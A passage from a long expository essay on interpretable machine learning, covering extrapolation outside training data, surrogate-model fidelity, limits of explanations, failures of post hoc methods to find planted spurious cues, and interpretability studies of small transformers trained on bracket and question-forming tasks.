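- A straight line, for which the best fit is 4 × speed − 70.

| Speed | True distance | Tree | Step-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | 180 ft | 152.5 ft | 180 ft | 170 ft |
| 70 mph | 245 ft | 152.5 ft | 180 ft | 210 ft |
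| 100 mph | 500 ft | 152.5 ft | 180 ft | 330 ft |

The tree and the step-shaped curve predict the same braking distance for every speed past their last step. The line keeps rising at the same rate, so its predictions at high speeds are closer to the truth but still dangerously low. At 10 mph, the line predicts a braking distance of −30 feet.

Sometimes it is better for a model's curves to level off at the ends. The lender's GAM, whose curves do this, gives the heavily indebted high earner a 23% chance of repayment, compared with 97% from the linear score. *GAMI-Net* (2020) notes that the curves of GAMs built from boosted trees are made entirely of flat steps, so these models always level off at the ends. Splines usually continue smoothly, and Chang and colleagues found that splines extrapolate too confidently where there are few data.

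A formula that fits better isn't necessarily safer. Suppose the engineers start with the correct formula, speed² ÷ 20, and add this term, where v is the speed:

0.000001 × (v − 20)(v − 30)(v − 40)(v − 50)(v − 60)

The extra term equals zero at all five tested speeds and changes the braking distance by less than half a foot anywhere between them, but it adds 672 feet at 100 mph. Testing at more speeds between 20 and 60 mph would hardly distinguish the formula with the term from the one without it. An engineer who knows why braking distance grows with the square of speed would reject the extra term.

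### How often models meet unfamiliar cases

When a model uses several features, a case can be new even if each of its values is familiar. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, imagine a medical dataset in which patients are aged 25 to 60, but the Hispanic patients are all between 30 and 40. A Hispanic patient aged 50 is within the overall age range, but the dataset contains no Hispanic patients of that age.

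To measure how often this happens, they used the convex hull of the training data. For two features, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the training points. In general, it contains every weighted average of the training cases. They count a new case as extrapolation if it is outside the hull, and they measure how far outside by finding the nearest point in the hull:

minimise ‖x − (w1x1 + ... + wnxn)‖, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

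Here x is the new case, x1 to xn are the training cases, and w1 to wn are their weights. Averaging a man and a woman would give a point that is half male, so the method can also require the nearest point to have a real category.

In the census income data, 52% of the test cases were outside the hull. For 7%, no training case had the same sex, race, country of origin, marital status and type of employer. In a set of credit records, 54% were outside the hull. The share was only about 15% for American veterans with HIV, a data set with more than 800,000 training records. One of the veterans outside the hull was a severely underweight 59-year-old man with a kidney filtration rate of 5. A rate below 60 indicates disease, and the nearest point in the hull had a rate of 88.

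These figures don't mean that models fail on half of all cases. Yousefzadeh and Cao say that a case outside the hull isn't necessarily out-of-distribution, and they didn't compare models' accuracy inside and outside it. Several of Chang and colleagues' GAMs had AUCs of about 93% on the census data, so these models are unlikely to have done very badly on the cases outside the hull. Some of the distances in the credit data are also doubtful, because the method treats values such as −8 for the share of a loan still owed as quantities, when they are apparently codes for missing information.

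A more basic objection is that when there are many features, almost every new case is outside the hull. Suppose a new case has a 1% chance of falling outside the training range on each of 100 independent features. The chance that it is within range on all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the hull is smaller than the box formed by those ranges. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than 100 dimensions, new cases almost never fall inside the hull. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that every test image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, is outside the hull of the training images. Balestriero and colleagues doubt that extrapolation, defined this way, is a good indicator of how well a model will perform.

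*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) examined the numbers in a network's last hidden layer instead of the raw inputs. Most test cases there were inside the convex hull of the training data, but measures of a case's closeness to that data tracked accuracy better than whether it was inside the hull.

In their reply *Clueless AI* (2022), Cao and Yousefzadeh say that many datasets have fewer than 100 features and that extrapolation can be common without being trivial. They want Article 13 of the EU's AI Act to require systems to report when they extrapolate and in which features. A loan officer may ignore a warning that appears on half of all applications, so a warning that the data contained nobody similar to the applicant would be more useful.

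### What experts can add

Defenders of readable models rightly reply that a black box trained on the same data has the same gaps, and that its users are less likely to find them. People who can read the model can compare it with what they already know, see where the data run out, and change the parts that look wrong.

In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) built GAM Changer, a tool for doing this. It displays a GAM's curves and the number of cases behind each part, and users can smooth, flatten or redraw a section. As they edit, the tool recalculates the model's accuracy and shows who is affected.

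A physician on the team used the tool to edit a model that predicted which children needed treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model predicted lower risk when blood pressure was very low, although doctors would expect higher risk. Only 19 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool had readings more than 20 points below normal for their age. The physician raised the predicted risk for very low readings, accepting that many of them were probably errors, because a false alarm is less harmful than a missed case of sepsis. Such edits can depend on values as well as medical knowledge. Wang and colleagues note that they might make the opposite choice in screening for prostate cancer, where false alarms do more harm.

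They also edited the pneumonia model, in which the predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, to about that of people 30 years younger. The drop might have been a quirk of a small sample, or people who live that long might recover unusually well. The team didn't know which, so to be cautious they gave these patients the same risk as slightly younger ones. Accuracy fell by 0.0004, which is two patients in 5,000.

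The small loss of accuracy is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the edit was right. Only 28 of the patients were affected, so accuracy would hardly have changed whatever the team had done to that part of the curve. An edit may still be right when accuracy falls much further, as it did when the engineers made the earthquake model follow known physics. Its test accuracy fell from 80% to 75% and its AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The changes corrected 56 predictions and introduced 109 new errors.

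One of those errors was at a site near a river where the ground had shaken strongly but hadn't slid. The original model classified the site correctly because it had learned that strong shaking near a river makes sliding much less likely, which contradicts the physics. The edited model got it wrong for a physically sensible reason. The test sites came from the same earthquake as the training sites, so the original model could benefit again from any pattern that had made up for the missing soil data. Data from a different earthquake would give a fairer comparison.

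Zhong and colleagues offer a way to limit such losses. Their program takes the curve a user asks for and finds the closest one that belongs to a nearly optimal model. In the diabetes data, two different requests to remove a jump in the blood pressure curve would have made the model worse, so the program returned curves with a smaller jump. This safeguard is sensible when the data are sound, but it may prevent an expert from making a needed correction when the data are misleading.

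Restricting the inputs takes less knowledge than redrawing a curve. The car engineers could have their model return no answer above 60 mph, and the lender could send unusual applicants to a loan officer. But limits on single features won't catch unfamiliar combinations, such as the 50-year-old Hispanic patient, and someone has to decide the cases the model doesn't answer.

Even people who use these models at work can disagree about what needs fixing. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a loan model. The model's estimate of repayment rose as debt went from 0% to 3% of income, so people with no debt looked slightly riskier than people with a little. Five of the seven said this made sense, since people without debts may have little experience of repaying loans. Two of those five flattened the curve anyway, one because they thought it was wrong to penalize people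 for having no debt. Another didn't want to change it without asking a finance expert. One participant worried that with such a tool, people "can just add whatever relationship they want".

Experts can't always tell whether a term in a model is right. The earthquake engineers changed only the curves and surfaces for groundwater depth, shaking strength and distance from the river, where they knew from physics which way the effects should go. They left the original model's most influential term, which combined shaking strength with elevation, as it was. Nobody fully understands how elevation relates to this kind of sliding, and the engineers thought it might be standing in for soil type or closeness to a river.

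## When the view is a simplified copy of the model

The earthquake engineers could read the model they were repairing. Nobody can read a neural network with millions of parameters that way, so reviewers often study a simplified copy. The safety argument assumed that readers see the model itself, so readers who see a simplified copy need to know how closely it matches the original.

### How people make the copy

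A surrogate is a model trained on another model's outputs. *ReasonX* (2026) builds one in a few lines of code that train a neural network, use it to label the training cases, and then train a decision tree on those labels instead of the true ones. The tree has at most three levels of questions, so a person can read it.

A surrogate can also be a set of rules. *Information-theoretic Evolution of Model Agnostic Global Explanations* (Verma and Gupta, 2021) describes a program called MAGIX that starts from individual predictions and finds the conditions that mattered to each one, using LIME, a method that fits a small linear model around a single case. It then joins these conditions into rules, keeping and recombining those that give the most information about the model's outputs. For a model that sorts mushrooms, one rule was that the model classifies any mushroom without an odour as edible.

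The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is its fidelity. If f is the original model and g is the surrogate,

fidelity = (number of test inputs x for which g(x) = f(x)) / (number of test inputs)

Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate matches the model, not whether the model is right, so a perfect copy of a terrible model has 100% fidelity. A surrogate can also score high without explaining anything. If a lender's network approves 95% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody has 95% fidelity. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) therefore also checks whether a surrogate imitates the model better than a simple reference predictor.

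A partial dependence plot summarises one feature at a time. To find the height of the curve at some value v, a computer gives every case in the data that value, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the model's outputs:

PD(v) = (f(v, c1) + f(v, c2) + ... + f(v, cN)) / N

Here c1 to cN are the values of the other features in the N cases. Repeating this for different values of v gives the whole curve. For a GAM, the plot of the average score has the same shape as the feature's own curve, because changing the feature changes every case's score by the same amount. In other models, the effect of one feature can depend on another, and then the average can mislead.

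### Effects that cancel out

Take the model f = x1 × x2, where x2 is +1 or −1 equally often, independently of x1. When x1 is 5, half the outputs are 5 and half are −5, so the average is 0. The same happens at every other value:

PD(v) = ½ × v + ½ × (−v) = 0

The plot for x1 is flat, although raising x1 by 1 increases the output by 1 in half the cases and decreases it by 1 in the rest. If x1 also averages zero, the plot for x2 is flat too, and neither input appears to affect the output.

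Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, produced this failure with a trained model. They generated 1,000 cases in which one feature had a slope of −5 when another was negative and +5 otherwise. An ensemble of trees learned both slopes, but its partial dependence plot was almost flat.

Goldstein and colleagues' remedy is to draw a separate curve for each case instead of averaging. In data on Boston house prices, the average curve for the age of the homes was largely flat, but the individual curves showed that the predicted price rose with age in some districts and fell in others. When they coloured the curves by the number of rooms, they found that the rising ones belonged to districts with larger homes.

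A reader still has to interpret hundreds of lines and think of the right feature to colour them by. Plotting two features together doesn't solve this, since a third feature may reverse their joint effect. *Function Trees* (2024) gives an example in which two features interact strongly but in opposite directions, depending on whether a third is −2 or 2.

*VINE* (2019) points out that strange outputs for improbable inputs can also distort the average. In the New York apartment experiments, a plot for bathrooms would treat every one-bedroom apartment as if it had three bathrooms, and the model's inflated prices for these would count as much as any others in the average.

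### How 99% fidelity becomes 80%

Suppose a surrogate tree matches the lender's network for every salaried applicant and for no self-employed ones. If 1% of the test applicants are self-employed, the tree's fidelity is 99%. If the lender then advertises to self-employed people and they become 20% of real applicants, fidelity falls to 80%, even though neither model has changed. The same arithmetic applies to any simplified copy, including one of the internals of a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models.

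The average can also hide a poor match on the case someone is asking about. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* tested surrogates for single predictions and found that most of the test inputs lay some distance from the case in question. The surrogate happened to match the model better on those distant inputs, so the overall score, though correct, mostly reflected them.

Even 100% fidelity doesn't show that a surrogate uses the same features as the model. Verma and Gupta imagine four borrowers: two Californians aged 27 and 31, and two Texans aged 21 and 22. The model uses state to predict that the Californians will repay and the Texans will default. A surrogate that predicts repayment only for people over 25 matches all four predictions. A reviewer who reads the surrogate will think that the model uses age, and will wrongly expect it to predict that a 40-year-old Texan will repay.

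The two temperature sensors raised a similar problem, but this one is easier to solve because the reviewer can invent a 40-year-old Texan and run the model on that case. A surrogate's designers can get as many labelled examples as they like this way, so a shortage of unusual cases in the data doesn't justify ignoring such cases.

### What Rao's theorem says

Better data can't make a short summary match a sufficiently complicated model everywhere. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a version of this using a few assumptions:

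- A model is a function f from inputs to outputs.
- An explanation is another function g, with the same kinds of inputs and outputs, that approximates f.
- The complexity of a function, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes it. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- People can understand an explanation if its complexity is below some limit.

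The theorem states that if K(g) is less than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then f(x) and g(x) differ for at least one input x. Otherwise, the short program for g would also compute f, but f has no program that short.

Rudin had argued that a completely faithful explanation would reproduce the model. Rao's version is more exact because it allows for a model that looks more complicated than it is. A network with a million parameters might compute only x1 × x2, and then a one-line summary could be perfect. But no general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so a reviewer usually can't tell whether a particular network has a short equivalent.

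We can show by counting that most functions have no short description. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations. A function assigns yes or no to each combination, so there are 2^1024 possible functions, a number with 309 digits. There are fewer than 2^101 descriptions of up to 100 bits, a number with 31 digits. Each description specifies at most one function, so almost all the functions have no description that short.

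The theorem guarantees only that the surrogate and the model differ on at least one input. It doesn't establish which input that is, how many others there are, or how large the differences are. A surrogate could differ from the model on a single combination of input values that will never occur, or on a fifth of next year's applicants.

Rao does say more about random functions, which have no pattern to summarise. For almost all functions of ten yes-or-no inputs, every 100-bit description gives the wrong answer for at least a quarter of the combinations. Rao claims the same for descriptions almost as long as a full list of the answers, but that can't be right, because a description that lists 600 of the 1,024 answers and uses "no" for the rest would typically be wrong for only about 21% of combinations. The proof works for descriptions up to roughly 18% as long as the full list, which easily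 covers the 100-bit case. But a trained model that predicts anything well has learned some pattern, so this result does little to show how badly a summary of the model must fail.

Another of Rao's results concerns smooth functions. One way to summarise such a function is to divide each feature's range into intervals and record one output for each combination of intervals. With ten intervals per feature, that takes 1,000 entries for three features and 10^20 for twenty. Rao takes this as a reason why models with many inputs are hard to explain. However, the calculation gives only an upper bound on the length needed, and some smooth functions need far less, such as a linear score with twenty features, which fits on one line.

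The table can also be much shorter if the data occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. But a table shortened this way leaves out inputs unlike the data, which are often the ones a safety reviewer is worried about.

Rao concludes that regulators can't have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error all at once. But the theorem shows only that the error isn't zero, so the error could still be negligible. Rao's lower limit on the worst error is the smallest amount by which any single output could change, and that amount need not grow as models become more complex.

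The advice to regulators is still sensible. Rao wants them to state how much error they will accept in an explanation, and for which inputs. It matters whether they mean average or worst-case error, because a limit on the average applies only to one mix of inputs, while a worst-case limit still holds if the mix changes.

The theorem also allows short statements that are true of a complicated model. For example, "An extra missed payment never raises the estimate" may hold for every input of a very large network. This statement isn't an explanation in Rao's sense, because it doesn't have to reproduce the network's outputs.

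### Rule sets on unfamiliar data

Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, measured how much less faithful a summary is to its model when the population changes. They used records of defendants from two states, students from two school districts and patients from two counties. In each case they summarised a five-layer neural network using one group and tested the summary on the other.

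One of the methods they tested, MUSE, produces a set of rules. They compared it with their own method, which looks for rules that still match the network after the worst of several small changes to each case's features. One version of their method produces a single set of rules, and another produces a separate set for each of several subgroups.

| Fidelity, first group → second group | Bail | School | Diabetes |
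|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 75% → 59% | 66% → 51% | 79% → 61% |
| Robust rules, one set | 64% → 61% | 65% → 63% | 73% → 69% |
| Robust rules, several sets | 82% → 77% | 73% → 71% | 84% → 78% |

MUSE lost more than a fifth of its fidelity each time. The single robust set lost much less, but on the bail data this was mainly because it started lower, and it ended only two points ahead of MUSE. Using several sets was better for both groups. But even before anything had changed, the best summaries mispredicted the network's output for 16% to 27% of the people in the first group.

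Verma and Gupta tested summaries of 20 rules on stranger inputs. They first used ordinary test cases. Then they drew each feature separately, at the frequencies found in the data, which breaks up the usual combinations. Finally they drew each feature evenly from its whole range, so that rare values became as likely as common ones. These are the results for MAGIX on three of their ten datasets:

| Dataset | Ordinary cases | Usual frequencies, new combinations | Values drawn evenly |
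|---|---|---|---|
| Statlog | 99.6% | 81.7% | 33.0% |
| Mushroom | 97.4% | 72.5% | 31.1% |
| Car | 94.1% | 93.3% | 94.2% |

The car figures barely changed, probably because that dataset already contains every possible combination of its six features. The other two results are alarming, but they may overstate the danger. Verma and Gupta count a case as a failure if no rule applies to it, but a reader who finds no applicable rule at least knows that the summary doesn't cover the case. Many of the artificial inputs may also be impossible in practice.

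Adding artificial inputs when fitting the rules helped with some datasets. Fidelity for evenly drawn values rose from 72% to 89% on basketball data but fell from 33% to 19% on Statlog. With only 20 rules, covering more kinds of input may mean covering each less well.

In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate of a network that predicts California house prices kept its fidelity for the tenth of homes with the highest incomes. For the tenth with the lowest incomes, its fidelity score fell to 0.289 because the network is highly nonlinear there. A reviewer who saw only the overall score would not know that the surrogate was least reliable for the poorest areas.

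### Looking for an unknown shortcut

Reviewers also use post hoc explanations to look for shortcuts that ordinary tests miss, such as the snow behind the wolves. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that such misleading cues are common in popular datasets.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal a cue that the reviewer doesn't already suspect. They trained networks on x-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a cue in one class of images: a small hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images made the network assign them to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10%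 of the time.

They tested three kinds of explanation. Heat maps highlight the parts of an image that affected the output most. Concept scores measure how much a network depends on an idea the user names, such as stripes. The third method lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

Heat maps usually highlighted the tag when a faulty network was given a tagged image, but they also highlighted it for sound networks that did not use it. Adebayo and colleagues scored how closely each map resembled one that highlighted only the tag. For the dog photographs, the four heat-map methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 with faulty networks and 0.73 to 0.81 with sound ones. A highlighted tag was therefore very weak evidence of a fault.

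Concept scores gave fewer false alarms and could detect the tag and the stripes, but only if the researchers tested for them. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the scores for faulty and sound networks did not differ significantly. The blurred background was hard to detect with either heat maps or concept scores, even when the researchers knew about it.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The answers ran from 1, "definitely not", to 5, "definitely". Some participants had a warning about possible misleading cues and others didn't. These are the median answers:

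| What participants saw | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people with both a warning and concept scores tended to reject the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't work when the cue is unknown. Their table is slightly more encouraging than that, since heat maps and concept scores lowered the faulty network's median rating from 4 to 3 even without a warning. An unsure reviewer might investigate further, but one who had to decide immediately might well approve the network.

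Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations may contain more information than people can see. For each kind of cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks to recognise simple shapes. They then trained another model to tell from an explanation whether it came from a faulty network, and tested it on networks it hadn't seen. On one of their two datasets, the model was right at least 98% of the time with heat maps, compared with 50% for guessing. It was this accurate even for images that didn't contain the cue and came from unaffected classes, where people could see nothing obviously wrong with the maps.

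This shows that a hidden cue can leave traces throughout a network's explanations, but it doesn't give reviewers a way to find one. The detector was trained on dozens of networks with the same planted cue, and someone who could assemble that training set would already know what to look for.

Later results are mixed. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which neither concept-based explanations nor examples of altered images helped people identify the features that biased a model. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, had more success by linking each prediction to regions of particular training images. This exposed shortcuts based on small patches that conventional heat maps had missed.

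It may also help to collect patterns from many explanations before showing anyone the results. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, looked for sounds that kept appearing in the explanations of an audio model's outputs. Their method reliably uncovered planted shortcuts, such as a model that used laughter to detect applause. A listener can notice this shortcut without suspecting it in advance, but still has to recognise that the recurring sound isn't applause.

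### Finding faults with an imperfect copy

A summary can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Verma and Gupta report that a digital marketing platform uses MAGIX to summarise the models that choose what each visitor to a website sees. One financial company runs two campaigns on the platform, for 9.2 million and 2.7 million users, with nearly 3,300 facts available about each user. Nobody could review explanations of individual decisions at that scale, so the company's marketers scan a daily report of about 300 rules. The rules match the model's behaviour 71% of the time on average. If a rule contradicts expert knowledge or the law, the marketers switch the model off and investigate.

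With 71% fidelity, some of those alarms will be false, but the only harm from a false alarm is an unnecessary investigation. The investigators can check the suspicious rule against the original model. If the rule suggests that the model treats people differently by age, they can change only the age in a few thousand records and see whether the outputs change.

A report with no suspicious rules is harder to interpret, because the model may be doing something unacceptable in the 29% of cases that the rules get wrong. The danger is greater if the developer has something to hide, since people can deliberately make post hoc explanations misleading.

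## Whether readings of a small neural network hold on new inputs

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and computations, whereas a surrogate imitates a model from the outside. They usually have to simplify what they find before they can understand it, and they mostly study it on inputs like the training data. Small networks trained on artificial tasks are a good place to test whether their explanations hold on new inputs, because the researchers know exactly which inputs are new and what the right answers are.

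### Attention and brackets

A transformer turns each token in a sequence into a list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers. Components called attention heads carry information between positions in the sequence. A head computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. If three positions have match scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are proportional to e², 1 and 1, or about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. People study these weights, called the attention pattern, because they seem to show which parts of the input the network is using.

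Two studies tested such readings using strings of brackets. In a properly nested string, each closing bracket matches the most recent opening bracket that is still open, so ([]) is properly nested and ([)] isn't. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open. Clauses in sentences and blocks in computer code nest in a similar way.

### A copy with four dimensions

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to continue strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. Each transformer had two layers, with one attention head per layer. The test was to choose the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions earlier.

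The networks had perfect accuracy on structures from the training data with the bracket types changed, and nearly perfect accuracy on new structures. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, their accuracy was about 75%.

Their internals looked understandable. The first head spread its attention widely and seemed to work out the depth at each position, and the second used the depth to find the most recent unmatched bracket. To see how the second head did this, the researchers collected its keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which lists of numbers vary most. Researchers often plot the data along the first few directions and infer an algorithm from the plot.

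Friedman and colleagues also built the simplified network that such a picture implies, by discarding all other directions from the second head's keys and queries. With only four dimensions left, the copy made the same predictions as the original on almost all familiar structures, an excellent result by the usual measure of fidelity. On new structures its predictions diverged considerably from the original's, although the original handled those structures almost perfectly. Because the familiar test strings were all short, they tested short and long new strings separately and found a gap in both.

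The copy's attention often went to a bracket that was wrong by two levels, which suggests that the copy kept a strong signal of whether the depth was odd or even but less information about the exact depth. That signal may be enough for simple strings, but the network needed the finer differences between depths for harder ones. The method treated those differences as unimportant because they accounted for little of the variation in the training strings.

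Another simplification had the opposite effect and made the network look better than it was. The researchers gave all the second head's attention to the position with the highest score, which would turn weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 into 1, 0 and 0. This copy was faithful to the original on familiar and new structures, but did slightly better on deeper strings. At these depths, the original gave some attention to other brackets even when the right one had the highest score, and the simplification removed that stray attention. A reviewer who studied the copy would have overestimated how well the network handled deep nesting. So reviewers can't correct for simplification by assuming that it always makes a network look worse, or always better.

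### The same test on computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger networks that predicted the next character in Java functions. They simplified one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters that the original network had predicted correctly. Agreement was lower for functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go, languages the networks had not seen in training, but not for Java functions with deeper nesting. The researchers suggest that code written by people contains other clues to which bracket comes next, so a less precise head has little effect on the prediction.

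The gap was largest for names that had already appeared in the function. With one attention head cut to 16 of its 64 dimensions, agreement on these names was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. The head seemed to find the earlier use of a name so that the network could copy it. Copying requires attending to exactly the right position, whereas a network can often predict a space or a keyword from the characters just before it.

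In another test with simple commands, the copies matched the originals as well on commands that used the word "jump" in new combinations as on familiar commands, and slightly less well on longer sequences. A simplified reading can therefore hold on some new inputs, but its score on familiar ones doesn't show where it will fail. Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. Explanations of a whole network often simplify many, which might make the gaps larger.

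Reviewers can check a copy against the original on any new inputs they think of, just as they could run the borrower model on an invented 40-year-old Texan. The danger is that the copy may differ from the original on inputs nobody thinks to try. Friedman and colleagues point to a similar problem in neuroscience, where early studies of the retina used simple bars and grids. Researchers could not have learned from those images that some cells respond only to an object moving differently from its background.

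### Forecasting which rule a network will use

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to forecast behaviour directly, without building a copy. They trained 270 transformers to accept or reject strings of round brackets. Half the training strings were properly nested. The other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore get everything right with either of two rules:

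- Counting rule: accept the string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- Nesting rule: accept it if the counts are equal and no closing bracket comes before its partner.

The counting rule and the nesting rule give different results for the string `())(`. Adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one gives running totals of 1, 0, −1 and 0. The counting rule accepts the string because the total ends at zero, but the nesting rule rejects it because the total falls below zero at the third bracket.

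The networks had one, two or three layers, with two or four heads per layer. The researchers also varied the random starting point, the order of the data and weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings like )( , which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are incorrectly nested. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, as the counting rule requires. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90% of the strings, but only three rejected all of them.

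To forecast these results, Li and colleagues used only familiar data and looked at attention from the end of the string, where the network gives its answer. They searched for heads that separated the brackets where the running total was below zero from all the others. If the total was below zero only at the third bracket, for example, such a head would give that bracket either the most attention or the least. A head counted if it separated the two groups on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

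Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings. Of all the networks that rejected most of the new strings, 68% had such a head. These are good results for a forecast made without any new strings, but two things made them easier to achieve. A network could count as following the nesting rule while still accepting almost half of the new strings. Nesting was also common, since only 2% of the two-layer networks leaned clearly towards counting.

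A stricter test applied the forecast to networks that had not been used to fit it. The scores below are AUCs for ranking nesting networks above the others, where 0.5 is chance.

| Basis of the forecast | Other networks with the same settings available | No networks with the same settings available |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a head that tracks bad nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
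| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the researchers had other networks with the same number of layers and the same weight decay, they could forecast better from those settings than by looking inside. Looking inside did better only when the combination of settings was new. It could still improve forecasts for known settings, because where results varied widely, networks with a nesting head usually rejected more of the new strings than networks without one. The 0.73 is also the fairer score for the heads. One-layer networks were easy to classify because they never learned nesting and never had these heads, and the harder test couldn't score their settings because every network had the same result.

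The heads missed about a third of the nesting networks, and *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a likely reason. It proves that a two-layer transformer can predict brackets perfectly even if its second layer gives every position equal attention, provided that the first layer supplies each bracket's type and depth. The network only needs the contributions of each matched pair to cancel out. In ([], the inner pair cancels, leaving the opening round bracket that still needs a partner. A reader could learn nothing about nesting from such an attention pattern. The networks that Wen and colleagues trained in the ordinary way also had very different attention patterns from one another, though all were at least 97% accurate.

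### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues' second experiment used 79 larger transformers trained to turn statements into questions. Two rules gave the right answer in every training example. One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary. The rules give different questions for the statement "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

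This time the researchers looked for heads that gave the main auxiliary more than a fifth of their attention on familiar sentences. Fifty-nine of the networks had such a head, and 76% of those 59 mostly used the grammatical rule on new sentences. Of all the networks that mostly used the rule on new sentences, 85% had such a head.

Those percentages imply that 53 of the 79 networks used the grammatical rule. Predicting that rule for every network would have been right 67% of the time, compared with 72% for predictions based on the heads. The heads were informative, since only about 40% of the networks without one used the grammatical rule, but a reviewer who relied on them would have been wrong for 28% of the networks.

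### Patterns that predict a rule and work against it

Researchers often test whether part of a network matters by disabling it and measuring how much worse the network performs, a method called ablation. Li and colleagues did this in the bracket networks by making every head spread its attention equally.

The effect of ablation depended on the kind of head. Some heads always gave more attention to positions where the running total was below zero. Ablating these heads made the networks follow the nesting rule less closely, as one would expect if the heads helped to carry it out. Other heads, which the researchers call sign-matching, gave more attention to those positions only when the whole string ended below zero. Networks with sign-matching heads were also more likely to follow the nesting rule, but ablating the heads made the networks follow it more closely, so the heads had been interfering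 with the rule.

That reversal appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on the familiar strings, which are all a forecaster has, ablating either kind tended to weaken the nesting rule. The results may differ partly because a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favouring the positions below zero on new strings. So a reviewer can't safely infer a head's role on new inputs from its pattern on familiar ones, even when that pattern helps to forecast what the whole network will do.

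Testing ablation only on familiar strings would also have been misleading. It lowered accuracy on them by only 0.6% on average, which might have suggested that attention patterns hardly mattered, and its effects there correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effects on new strings. In the question-forming networks, disabling the predictive heads changed the average result by less than one percentage point on new sentences and not at all on familiar ones.

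Li and colleagues conclude that researchers can predict a network's behaviour without explaining its causes. They compare their method to genetic studies that link red hair with a different response to painkillers. A safety reviewer who only has to approve or reject a network can use a reliable warning sign whatever its cause. But repairing the network requires knowing the cause, because removing a sign-matching head to stop a network from nesting could have the opposite effect.

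### A shortcut left over from training

Some of the one-layer networks followed neither rule on the new strings. They accepted every string that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 did this.

The networks can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings. It would accept every properly nested string and about half of the strings with unequal counts, giving an accuracy of about 75%, but the networks scored at least 99%. Yet they did use it on strings with equal counts and bad nesting.

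Li and colleagues think the shortcut was a leftover from early training that the networks had learned to suppress only on familiar strings. Two observations support this. One-layer networks that ended up counting often passed through a stage where their scores on new strings matched the shortcut's. And all 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay, which tends to remove parts a network no longer needs, ended up counting. The researchers could check individual answers at only five saved points in training, so they can't be certain that the networks were using the same shortcut at every such stage.

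A reviewer would have had little chance of finding the shortcut with ordinary methods. A test on familiar strings would have shown near-perfect accuracy. Searching for nesting heads would not have helped, because none of the one-layer networks had any, whether they counted or used the shortcut. Earlier versions of the network might have given a clue, if the developer had kept them and the reviewer had thought to test them on unusual strings.

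### What the forecasts depended on

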